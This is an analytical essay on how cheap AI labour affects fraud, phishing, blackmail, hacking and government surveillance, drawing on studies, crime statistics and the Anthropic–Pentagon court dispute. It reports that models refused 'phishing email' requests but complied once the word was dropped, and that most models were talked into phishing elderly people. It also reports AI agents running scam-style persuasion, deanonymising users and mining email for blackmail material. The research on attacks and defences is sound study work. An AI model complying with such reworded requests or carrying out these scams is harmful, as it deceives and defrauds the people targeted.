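In the invented city, one campaign that approaches every resident costs $50,000 and takes in $2 million. If each victim can pay only once, forty such campaigns would together cost as much as they stole, and a forty-first would put them at a loss overall. After forty campaigns, every resident would have been approached forty times, but the total stolen would still be $2 million. If each approach wasted a minute, residents would lose about 670,000 hours, worth $10 million at $15 an hour. Herley makes a similar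 point about spam, where the harm to people who never pay may be many times what the attackers take from those who do.

Some victims probably pay more than once. Herley suggests that people who have fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a second one that offers to recover their money.

Hughes and colleagues found signs of crowding on the forums. Romance scammers complained that chatbots were drawing away the lonely people they used to exploit and that the remaining targets had become suspicious. Some moved upmarket, and one user advised another, who was working with a real woman, to emphasise that she was real and charge more. People who ran junk websites for advertising money used AI to produce more pages as the income from each page fell. Since January 2026, many users have announced that they had finished a software project with AI, then complained that they couldn't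 make money from it. Beginners gained little hacking ability from chatbots, partly because they could already get ready-made scripts, and the researchers' main advice is not to panic.

Their evidence comes from forums that anyone can join, and it ends in mid-2026. They saw little direct evidence about fraud with faked voices and video, which they think is mostly the work of more professional groups. Criminals who find something profitable also have good reason to keep quiet about it. And the public can still suffer large losses when criminals earn little. In the invented city, residents still lose the full $2 million when the thieves' profits fall to zero.

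### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use cheap labour too. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), four language models classified the intention behind emails. They were good at detecting malicious ones, sometimes better than people but often slightly less accurate. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* reports that asking whether there could be anything suspicious about an email, instead of asking what its intention was, more than doubled the chance of a correct detection without many more false alarms. But the models often changed their answer when asked "Are you certain?" Current models should do better than these early ones.

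A filter that blocks half of all scam messages roughly halves the number of victims, but it doesn't make the attacker give up. At 5 cents a message, the filter in the invented city would have to block more than 96% of messages before people outside the list were no longer worth contacting. Models also make filtering harder because they can word every message differently, while older filters, as Hughes and colleagues explain, depend on criminals reusing the same wording.

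Herley suggested wasting scammers' effort on decoys, targets that look promising but never pay. A chatbot can be a convincing decoy. But decoys work by using up the attacker's labour, so they are a weak defence when labour is cheap. If each approach costs $20, adding 20,000 decoys to the list of 10,000 would wipe out the profit. If each costs 5 cents, it would take almost 12 million decoys. Decoys that kept a conversation going for months would work better, because they would raise the cost of each approach.

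Checks on payments are more robust, because a bank that stops a suspicious transfer saves the money however little the scammer spent on persuasion. Schneier and Raghavan expected defences to catch up eventually, but only after a period in which genuine messages became much harder to tell from fake ones.

### When more becomes different

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, argues in *AI and problems of scale* that "a change in scale can itself be a change in principle". People accept police listening to one phone call with a warrant, but not to all calls all the time. Fake nudes have been online as long as the web has existed, but it seems a different problem when a schoolboy can make thousands of them from photographs of his classmates. Revenue from recorded music fell by more than half between 2000 and 2014, after people had told the industry that the file-sharing service Napster was no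 different from mix tapes. Evans also warns that some uses of technology make people uncomfortable only because they are new, and that people may later decide they don't mind them.

For someone who loses $2,000, the crime is much the same whether a person or a model carried it out. The amount of fraud matters more for arrangements that work only because fraud is rare. American banks can afford to refund stolen money because they spread the losses over all their customers. People respond quickly to a call from a relative in trouble because such calls are nearly always genuine. Believing the caller is sensible when one call in 10,000 is fake, but if one in three is fake, families need some other way to check, and people in real trouble wait longer for help. This could happen even if the number of victims hardly rose, because trust depends on the share of approaches that are fake, and cheap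 labour increases fake approaches far more than it increases successful thefts.

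## Measured effects on fraud, extortion and hacking

Cheap persuasion should lead to many more fraud attempts and a smaller rise in the number of victims. Experiments can test whether a model works well enough to replace a fraudster, and official statistics record reported losses. Connecting the two is difficult because victims rarely learn who or what wrote the messages.

### Emails that people click

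*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, late 2024) was an early test of automated spear phishing. The researchers recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly split them into four groups.

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
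|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with a person checking | 56% |

For the AI groups, a tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email tailored to it. The profile was accurate and useful 88% of the time. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person. At $15 an hour, that labour costs $8.50, roughly 200 times the tool's cost of about 4 cents an email.

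However, the experts matched the AI without doing that work. They wrote one email, an invitation to apply for interdisciplinary research jobs, and sent it to their whole group. It succeeded because students and researchers have a lot in common, and the researchers who ran the study doubt that it would work on a more varied audience. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. It is good evidence that AI can write emails people click, but much weaker evidence that AI matches an expert at writing them.

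For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send 268 emails written by chatbots to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, or about one click for every 22 emails. No comparison group received emails written by people, so the test can't show whether AI made the volunteers easier to fool. The gap between this 11% and the students' 54% doesn't mean that older people are more careful, because these emails, such as one offering free coffee at a charity event, were not based on research into each recipient.

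One of the people who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, had also recently fallen for a real phishing scam. He lost no money because his bank declined the transaction.

Refusals did little to stop either project. In 2024, most models refused to write a "phishing email" but wrote the same message when the researchers called it an "email". In 2025, Heiding and Lermen sent 40 requests to each of six models, and four of the six complied at least 70% of the time with at least one style of request. Claude and GPT-5 were the least helpful to a scammer.

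Models can also filter out phishing emails. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. That is just above the 96% detection rate that would make emailing the whole invented city unprofitable at 5 cents a message. But with only 18 legitimate emails in the test, a filter that wrongly flags one in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none. Heiding and Lermen also point out that attackers can run the same model themselves and reword a message until it passes.

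### A week of conversation

The long cons that Schneier and Raghavan warned about are harder to test because they take weeks or months. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-week version. Its 22 participants believed they were chatting on WhatsApp with two people for a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made small typos, broke up long messages and waited before replying. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

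The AI persuaded 46% of participants (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Participants also trusted the AI more, and one called its companionship "almost addictive". They sent it at least 70% of their messages.

Real scammers would probably have done better than the human partners, who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so part of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The study shows that a 2025 model could keep up the friendly part of a scam for a week, but it does not measure how much more money such a model would bring in.

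Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in the scam industry, most of them survivors of trafficking into compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff spent their time finding victims and winning their trust. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in victims' messages to get draft replies, and also used it to polish their tone or translate into languages such as Arabic and Italian.

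None of the insiders described a scam that a model ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. This complicates the cost-lowering argument, which usually compares a model with a paid worker. Model prices have kept falling, so models may now be cheaper. Police raids could also make models the better option for gangs, since a gang that runs its conversations on software doesn't need to hold captives in a compound.

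Even a free model might not remove the next bottleneck, the senior specialists who extract the money. The compounds hand the conversation to these specialists once a victim trusts the scammer, and insiders thought this stage too important to leave to a machine. If the specialists are already busy, cheaper conversation would mostly leave more victims waiting for them.

Three widely used moderation tools flagged none of the romance-scam conversations the researchers tested. Most of the messages were friendly, so filters for harmful content had nothing to detect.

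### Reported losses

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, and fraud accounted for 85% of the losses, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion and romance scams for $929 million, according to the FBI's breakdown.

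The 2025 report was also the first to count AI-related complaints separately. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. If all of those AI-related losses happened only because of AI, they would account for about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase since 2024.

The FBI's figure for AI-related fraud is probably far too low, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. They might spot a faked video of a celebrity, but a love letter polished by ChatGPT looks like any other. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of investment-scam losses were AI-related, about 7% of the total, and the FBI accepts that its count may be too low. Yet all 34 of the later insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT,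 and their compounds make money from fake investments.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for fraud that involved AI, but the figure could still be too high as an estimate of the fraud AI caused. Some of those scams would have worked without AI, and a complaint could presumably mention AI because the scammer was selling shares in a fake AI company.

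Heiding and colleagues noted that phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to about 300,000 in 2023. By 2025 they had fallen by more than a third, to 191,561, even as AI-written phishing was catching up with experts' work. The fall does not necessarily mean that phishing has become less common. People report phishing when they recognise it, and someone deceived by a more convincing email may be counted as the victim of an investment scam instead. But anyone who uses the earlier rise as evidence of AI's effect also has to explain the later fall.

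Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in Britain in 2025, 4% more than the year before, while the number of cases rose 11% to a record 4.06 million, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026). The average loss per case therefore fell by about 6%, to roughly £315. Cheap labour would tend to produce more cases and smaller losses per case, but so would a glut of stolen card numbers. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, counts fraud on two cards with the same owner as two cases, so one victim can account for more than one case.

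The British fraud category most relevant to persuasion is authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. These losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, which City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* attributes partly to AI. Even without adjusting for inflation, they were still slightly lower than the £583.2 million lost in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. This doesn't show that AI had no effect, because it may have raised losses while better bank checks reduced them. It does rule out the simple forecast that this kind of fraud would reach a new high every year once chatbots arrived.

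In its press release, UK Finance blames criminals who exploit "advances like AI to industrialise operations", but it doesn't estimate how much of the rise AI caused. Its members have a financial stake in the answer, because banks and other providers refunded £354.3 million of the authorised losses and want technology and telecoms companies to share the cost.

Scammers in the United States and Britain had much the same models available, yet reported losses rose 26% in one country and 4% in the other. Some of the difference must come from how each country collects its figures, since the American total depends on victims choosing to complain and covers many more kinds of crime, while the British total comes from financial firms. Neither percentage can be used to estimate AI's effect.

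### Finding AI's share

"AI's share of fraud" can mean two quantities. One is the share of losses from scams in which criminals used AI at some point. This share will approach 100% as chatbots become ordinary office tools, much as nearly all fraud already involves a phone or a computer. The other is the amount by which losses would fall if criminals could not use AI, which is counterfactual uplift measured in money.

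Investigators could estimate the first by checking the gangs' devices and accounts for chatbot use in a random sample of solved cases. The sample needs to be random because cases that make the news are more likely to include something striking, such as a cloned voice.

The second requires comparing frauds that AI helps a lot with frauds that it helps very little. Translation is a promising case, because a scam compound with no Italian speakers gains much more from ChatGPT when it targets Italians than when it targets people whose language its workers already know. Suppose losses to these scams rose 50% among Italian speakers and 20% among the others. If banks and police had treated both groups alike, the extra 30 percentage points would roughly estimate what translation added. The estimate would leave out any effect AI had on both groups equally.

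Records from inside the compounds would also help. If each worker used to handle 20 conversations and now handles 60, labour has become cheaper, regardless of the national totals. Gressel and colleagues found only small trials in which one worker used a model to talk to several victims at once, so there may have been little increase to measure in 2025.

### Blackmail from a victim's own files

Ordinary ransomware locks everybody's files in the same way, and a victim with good backups can refuse to pay. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that many people would pay more to keep a secret than to recover their files. Criminals have rarely looked for such secrets because somebody would have to read everything on each machine.

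The researchers tested whether a model could do the reading, using half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They sorted the emails by employee and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe everyone that person wrote to. It identified one married man who was secretly meeting a colleague. A keyword search would not have been enough, because the evidence was spread over many emails that seemed innocent on their own.

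Processing the whole collection with that model would cost several thousand dollars, and no cheaper model found the affair reliably. A blackmailer would have had to extort that much from this one man to break even. At a hundredth of the price, the search would cost tens of dollars, and the attack would be profitable even if most victims refused to pay. Such a drop is plausible, since Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 and was more accurate at finding passwords in the same emails.

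The password test was already closer to being profitable. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords for about $1.50, but nearly a third of the items it flagged were wrong. A language model found over 600 for between $60 and $100, with fewer than 5% wrong. A thief would profit from the extra passwords if each sold for more than about 40 cents. The researchers also used models to search 540 photographs from one of their own phones and found relatives' addresses and dates of birth, and medical details from a scanned invoice.

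In his November 2025 essay, Carlini wrote that there is very likely something blackmailable about every person, and that recent malware "has begun to do exactly this". One affair among 150 people is weak evidence for "every person", although a phone holds far more private material than an office inbox did in 2001. He doesn't say how many people the new malware has hit.

Official figures are unlikely to reveal it soon. The FBI received 89,129 complaints of extortion in 2025, but that total doesn't separate threats based on someone's real emails from bluffs sent to a million addresses. People who pay to keep an affair secret also have a reason not to report the extortion.

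### Hacking in autumn 2026

Obscure software used to be partly protected because no competent hacker would bother with it. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked by hand and confirmed that 19 were, three of them seriously. The search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw, which they considered too expensive for criminals at the time.

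Eighteen months later, cheap automated hacking had become a practical problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software originally meant for companies testing their own defences. The software lets a model plan and carry out a break-in, and attackers ran it on cheap open-weight models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. These systems worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

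However, the agency found nothing new in the flaws that attackers were using, and it didn't think the software let them do anything beyond a typical attacker's abilities. The attacks were also noisy enough to detect easily, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This assessment, from an agency that handles the incidents, closely matches the cost-lowering argument.

The "marked rise" is unquantified, though, and AI-assisted attacks could increase simply because existing hackers started using AI. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if much of the increase since September came from hackers changing their methods, or if the agency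 learned of more attacks during those three weeks.

Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The October rate was about 52 a day, five times September's rate and 15 times the previous fiscal year's average. The figures leave out financial and telecoms companies, so the true number is higher.

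Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the counts don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and the sudden jump could have other causes. One is breaches at suppliers, which Nippon.com covered a month later in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If every client of a hacked supplier files its own report, a single break-in could account for dozens of reports. Alarming headlines may also have led companies to check their systems and find older intrusions. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain a fivefold rise by themselves, and the timing matches what the NCSC saw in Britain.

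The number of known software flaws is also growing. According to Martin, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". The project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core software in one month.

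Even if attackers kept exploiting the same small share of these flaws, the number exploited would grow with the total. If the share is 1% and the yearly total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws rises from 500 to 1,000, and a company that runs the affected software has twice as many urgent repairs to make. If AI mostly found trivial flaws that no attacker wanted, the share would fall. But a low share soon after a surge would be weak evidence of this, because attackers would have had little time to use the newest flaws.

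Twice as many exploited flaws need not mean twice as many break-ins, because attackers with more ways in might use each one less often. This could be another reason British officials had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws.

### What AI companies report

AI developers can see what criminals type into their models, but police and victims can't. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models. Such counts depend on how hard a company looks as well as how much crime there is, and they leave out criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers.

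Google's account mostly agrees with the NCSC's. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told a US House subcommittee in June that attackers had used AI to increase the scale, speed and sophistication of their operations (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). In one of her examples, North Korean hackers sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse ways of exploiting known flaws, and built a collection that would have been impractical to manage by hand.

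She also described one case in which AI did more than speed up old methods. Criminals had used a model to help find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google and the maker fixed it first. This was the only such case her group had confirmed, although she expected that other such exploits were already in use. Finding these flaws used to require rare skill, so if criminals regularly use AI to do it, some will gain an ability they lacked as well as save time.

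Joyce's testimony also recommends AI tools for defence, including Google's own CodeMender, which finds and repairs flaws. Google stands to gain if legislators conclude that human defenders can no longer keep up. But AI developers also benefit from reporting that criminals used their models only for familiar tricks, because this implies that the models added little. The NCSC has no AI model to sell, so its finding that the autumn attacks were cheaper and faster but not new is better evidence than the same finding from a developer.

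## Surveillance that used to cost too much

Cheap AI labour also helps people who want to watch others. Some are stalkers or suspicious employers, but the most powerful work for governments. In the past, even a government with few scruples could closely watch only a small part of its population, because surveillance took so many staff.

### Expense as protection

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a GPS tracker that police had attached to a suspect's car for 28 days. Police had long been free to follow cars on public roads, but watching one constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so they would have done it only in an unusually important case. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The legal scholar Harry Surden calls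 such protections structural rights. They can work as well as a law, but a cheap new device can remove them without any vote or court ruling.

Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what each way of tracking someone would cost federal agents. They put an agent's time at about $50 an hour and assumed that following a person covertly takes five agents. For a GPS tracker, they counted four hours of agents' time to install and remove it, plus a $40 monthly fee. For phones, they used what phone companies charged police in 2009. The last column divides $1 million by their estimate of each method's cost for 28 days.

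| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | People that $1 million covers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | 29 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | 5 |
| One car with two agents | $105 | 14 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | 5 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | 4,166 |
| Phone location, most expensive company | $4.17 | 357 |
| Phone location, cheapest company | $0.04 | 33,333 |

Bankston and Soltani suggest a rule of thumb for courts: a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Following a suspect with five cars costs about 770 times as much as using a GPS tracker, so GPS tracking easily meets this test. The radio beepers of the 1980s don't, because two agents still had to drive behind the suspect. Bankston and Soltani want police to be more efficient, but they argue that a sudden jump in police power needs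 new legal limits. This is their reply to the objection that the rule punishes police for being efficient.

American law already keeps one kind of search slow deliberately. As *AI and problems of scale* points out, it bars the federal firearms agency from storing gun records in a searchable database, so staff have to look through them by hand.

### The step that still needed people

These estimates cover only the cost of collecting the information. Agents who follow a suspect see what he does as he does it, but someone has to review the records of 33,333 phones. If an analyst at $50 an hour spent an hour a day on each person, the review would cost $1,400 per person over 28 days. Even at the cheapest phone company's price, the $1 million would then cover only 699 people. If a model could do the same review for 5 cents per person per day, the $1 million would cover 31,847 people. Both review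 costs are invented, but when collection costs this little, almost any realistic amount of human reading will cost more than the tracking.

Carlini describes how surveillance came to need fewer people. In 1900, a government that wanted to know where a dissident went and what he said had to send people to follow him and listen from nearby. By the 1950s, one person could listen in on many phone lines, which led Congress and the courts to restrict wiretapping. Following someone still took a team. By the 2000s, one person at a desk could track almost anyone online. Software can now follow a person across thousands of cameras and turn phone calls into searchable text.

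People still had to work out what all this material meant. A keyword search can find every call in which someone said "I could kill him", but a person then has to decide which callers were planning a murder and which were just complaining about someone. Carlini worries that language models can take over this step as well.

He also expects cheap monitoring to change how governments enforce minor laws. Nearly everyone breaks some of these laws, for example by driving slightly too fast or with a broken tail light, and gets away with it because a police officer has to be there and think it worth the trouble. A government that could detect every offence might punish them all. It might instead punish only its critics, which seems worse because each fine would be legal.

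### Naming anonymous users

Many people post online under a pseudonym and assume that nobody will bother to find out who they are. This is usually a safe assumption if finding out takes a skilled investigator several hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much of the investigator's work a model can do. (Carlini advised on the research, so it isn't fully independent support for his argument.)

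The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. It gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

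People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their posts than a whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They also ran a smaller test on scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they couldn't be certain.

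For a larger test, they searched among about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts of 987 people with LinkedIn profiles. Models summarised what each account revealed about its owner, software picked out the 100 accounts most similar to each profile, and more capable models chose the most likely match and rated their confidence in it. When the researchers set the confidence cutoff so that nine in ten accepted matches were correct, the system found about 55% of the people. An older statistical method found 0.1% at the same level of accuracy.

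Having more candidates to search makes a person only somewhat harder to find, and posting less helps more. The system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues estimate about 45% among a million by extending the trend. In a test on Reddit film discussions, the system linked two sets of posts by the same person 3% of the time if the sets had one film in common and 48% if they had ten or more.

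The models relied on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at a lower cost, as we would expect from the cost-lowering argument. The study measures only what models can do, so it doesn't show how often people use them this way.

### Catch and Revoke

On 6 March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department had started a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* quotes the report as saying that AI would help review the social media of "tens of thousands" of student visa holders. Officials were looking for sympathy with terrorism expressed after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. They also planned to check government databases, news reports and lawsuits by Jewish students for visa holders arrested at campus protests, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's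 *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students*.

Court documents confirm that the programme existed, but the public evidence that it used AI is weaker. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* lists a State Department cable of 28 February 2025 with "Catch and Revoke" in its title. In a separate, ongoing lawsuit, EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search noncitizens' posts for views it dislikes.

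Nobody outside the government seems to know how many students lost their visas because of AI. The State Department said it revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, according to AIP's *Developments following reactivations*, but that total covers revocations for any reason. Some of the best-known cases needed no AI. Immigration officers detained Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student, after she had written an opinion piece that anyone could read in her university's student newspaper.

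AI would matter more for very large reviews. The State Department has said it is checking more than 55 million visa holders for possible violations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge rules State Department can’t deny visas using Trump travel ban*. If officials paid $50 an hour spent half an hour on each visa holder, the review would cost about $1.4 billion.

A federal judge ruled on 30 September 2025 that the student deportation policy was unconstitutional. The department's spokesman said it would "continue to revoke the visas" of people who endangered citizens (Kreighbaum, 2025, *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*). Stanford's student newspaper later won a similar case, according to NOTUS's *Judge Rules Rubio’s Efforts to Deport Students Violated Their Right*. The newspaper had told the court that international students were afraid to write articles in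 case they lost their visas, a harm that did not depend on whether any official or model ever read their posts.

### Watchers who can refuse

Carlini also worries that a model won't object to the work. A person who spends all day reading strangers' messages may come to find the job creepy or wrong, and can then refuse to do it or talk to a journalist.

An abusive surveillance programme is less likely to be exposed from within if it has fewer staff. Suppose 500 analysts work on one, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of them will. If a model replaces all but five of them, the chance falls to about 5%. Real analysts don't decide independently, since agencies hire people who believe in the work, and secret police forces have rarely had trouble finding staff. But each person who knows about the programme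 still adds some risk of exposure.

Commercial models refuse some requests, and Lermen and colleagues' agent seems to have refused to identify some of the scientists. But an agency that replaces 500 analysts with a model has to deal with one company's policy rather than the possible moral objections of 500 people. If it dislikes the policy, it can negotiate, switch suppliers or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

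### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to keep such a policy. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. The terms for military use allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not been written with this in mind.

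The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and that doing so would be illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's restriction would limit what the Pentagon could lawfully do only if some kinds of mass surveillance are legal. Current law might allow an agency to have a model compile a profile of everyone in a city from public posts. The two sides could therefore both oppose "mass surveillance" and still disagree about what Claude should be allowed to do.

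The Pentagon has a good argument too. Voters can't remove a software company as they can a government, and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier who might object to an operation. An official complained in a memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and said this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. An analyst who asked such a question would be doing roughly what Carlini values in human watchers, but the Pentagon treated the executive's question as a reason for distrust.

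Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's final demand on 26 February 2026. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the majority opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude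 Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought Anthropic met this definition, however good its intentions, because it shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. They also accepted the Pentagon's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

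The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the two courts differed on motive. The majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was aimed at saboteurs, not at suppliers who openly restrict how customers use a product. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

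On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The full court will probably agree to rehear it, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

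Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, and Anthropic could win both cases without preventing such surveillance. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which may discourage other suppliers from refusing.

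The restriction was weak even while it was in force. Lin described it as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. An analyst who reads the files can see misuse and refuse to take part or leak it, but Anthropic would have had to hear about it from someone else. The restriction also protected only Americans, so a similar term in a State Department contract might not have protected foreign students.

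### When the user is the government

Refusals add cost and delay for fraudsters, who have to hide who they are and what they want, but a government agency can sign a contract for a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's commercial model has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. The version for national security customers only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

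Even without a special version, an agency could do much of its surveillance through requests that look harmless. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can stop people from identifying anonymous users, because the researchers' method consists of summarising, searching and ranking. A refusal might still slow down an impatient stalker with an ordinary subscription.

Governments also don't need to recover the cost of approaching their targets, as fraudsters do. A fraudster who picks the wrong target wastes his own effort, but a student whom a model wrongly flags may lose her visa. Fraud victims usually discover the loss and can go to the police, whereas people under secret surveillance may never find out, and the police may be the ones watching them.

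This harm is also hard to classify as misuse. The State Department said its deportation policy protected Americans, but judges later said it violated the Constitution. A developer trying to prevent misuse would have had to take a side months before any court ruled.

### Old archives, false alarms and the law

Governments spied on whole populations long before language models. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* cites an estimate that surveillance by the US National Security Agency cost $574 a year per taxpayer. People wrote alarmed books about databases in the 1960s and 1970s, and Evans thinks some of the alarm was panic and some was entirely correct.

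This is a good reason not to blame language models for mass surveillance in general. But an agency that collects more messages than its staff can read leaves most people with some of the old protection, and that protection can disappear retroactively. Someone who posted under a pseudonym in 2015 may have judged correctly that nobody would spend a day identifying her, but her posts are still online, and identifying her now costs a few dollars.

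A more practical objection is that most of the people flagged would be harmless, because real threats are as rare among visa holders as malicious requests are among chatbot users. If one in 10,000 of the 55 million visa holders is a threat, a model that flags 90% of the threats and 1% of everyone else would flag about 5,000 threats and 550,000 harmless people. An agency that cared about accuracy would need officials to check all of the roughly 555,000 people flagged.

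But the checking would not make surveillance expensive again. Having officials spend half an hour on each person the model flagged would cost about $14 million. Even if the model cost another 5 cents per visa holder, the total would be about $17 million, compared with $1.4 billion for officials to review everyone. An agency could also set the model to flag only the clearest cases. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9% of those matches while keeping nine in ten of its answers correct.

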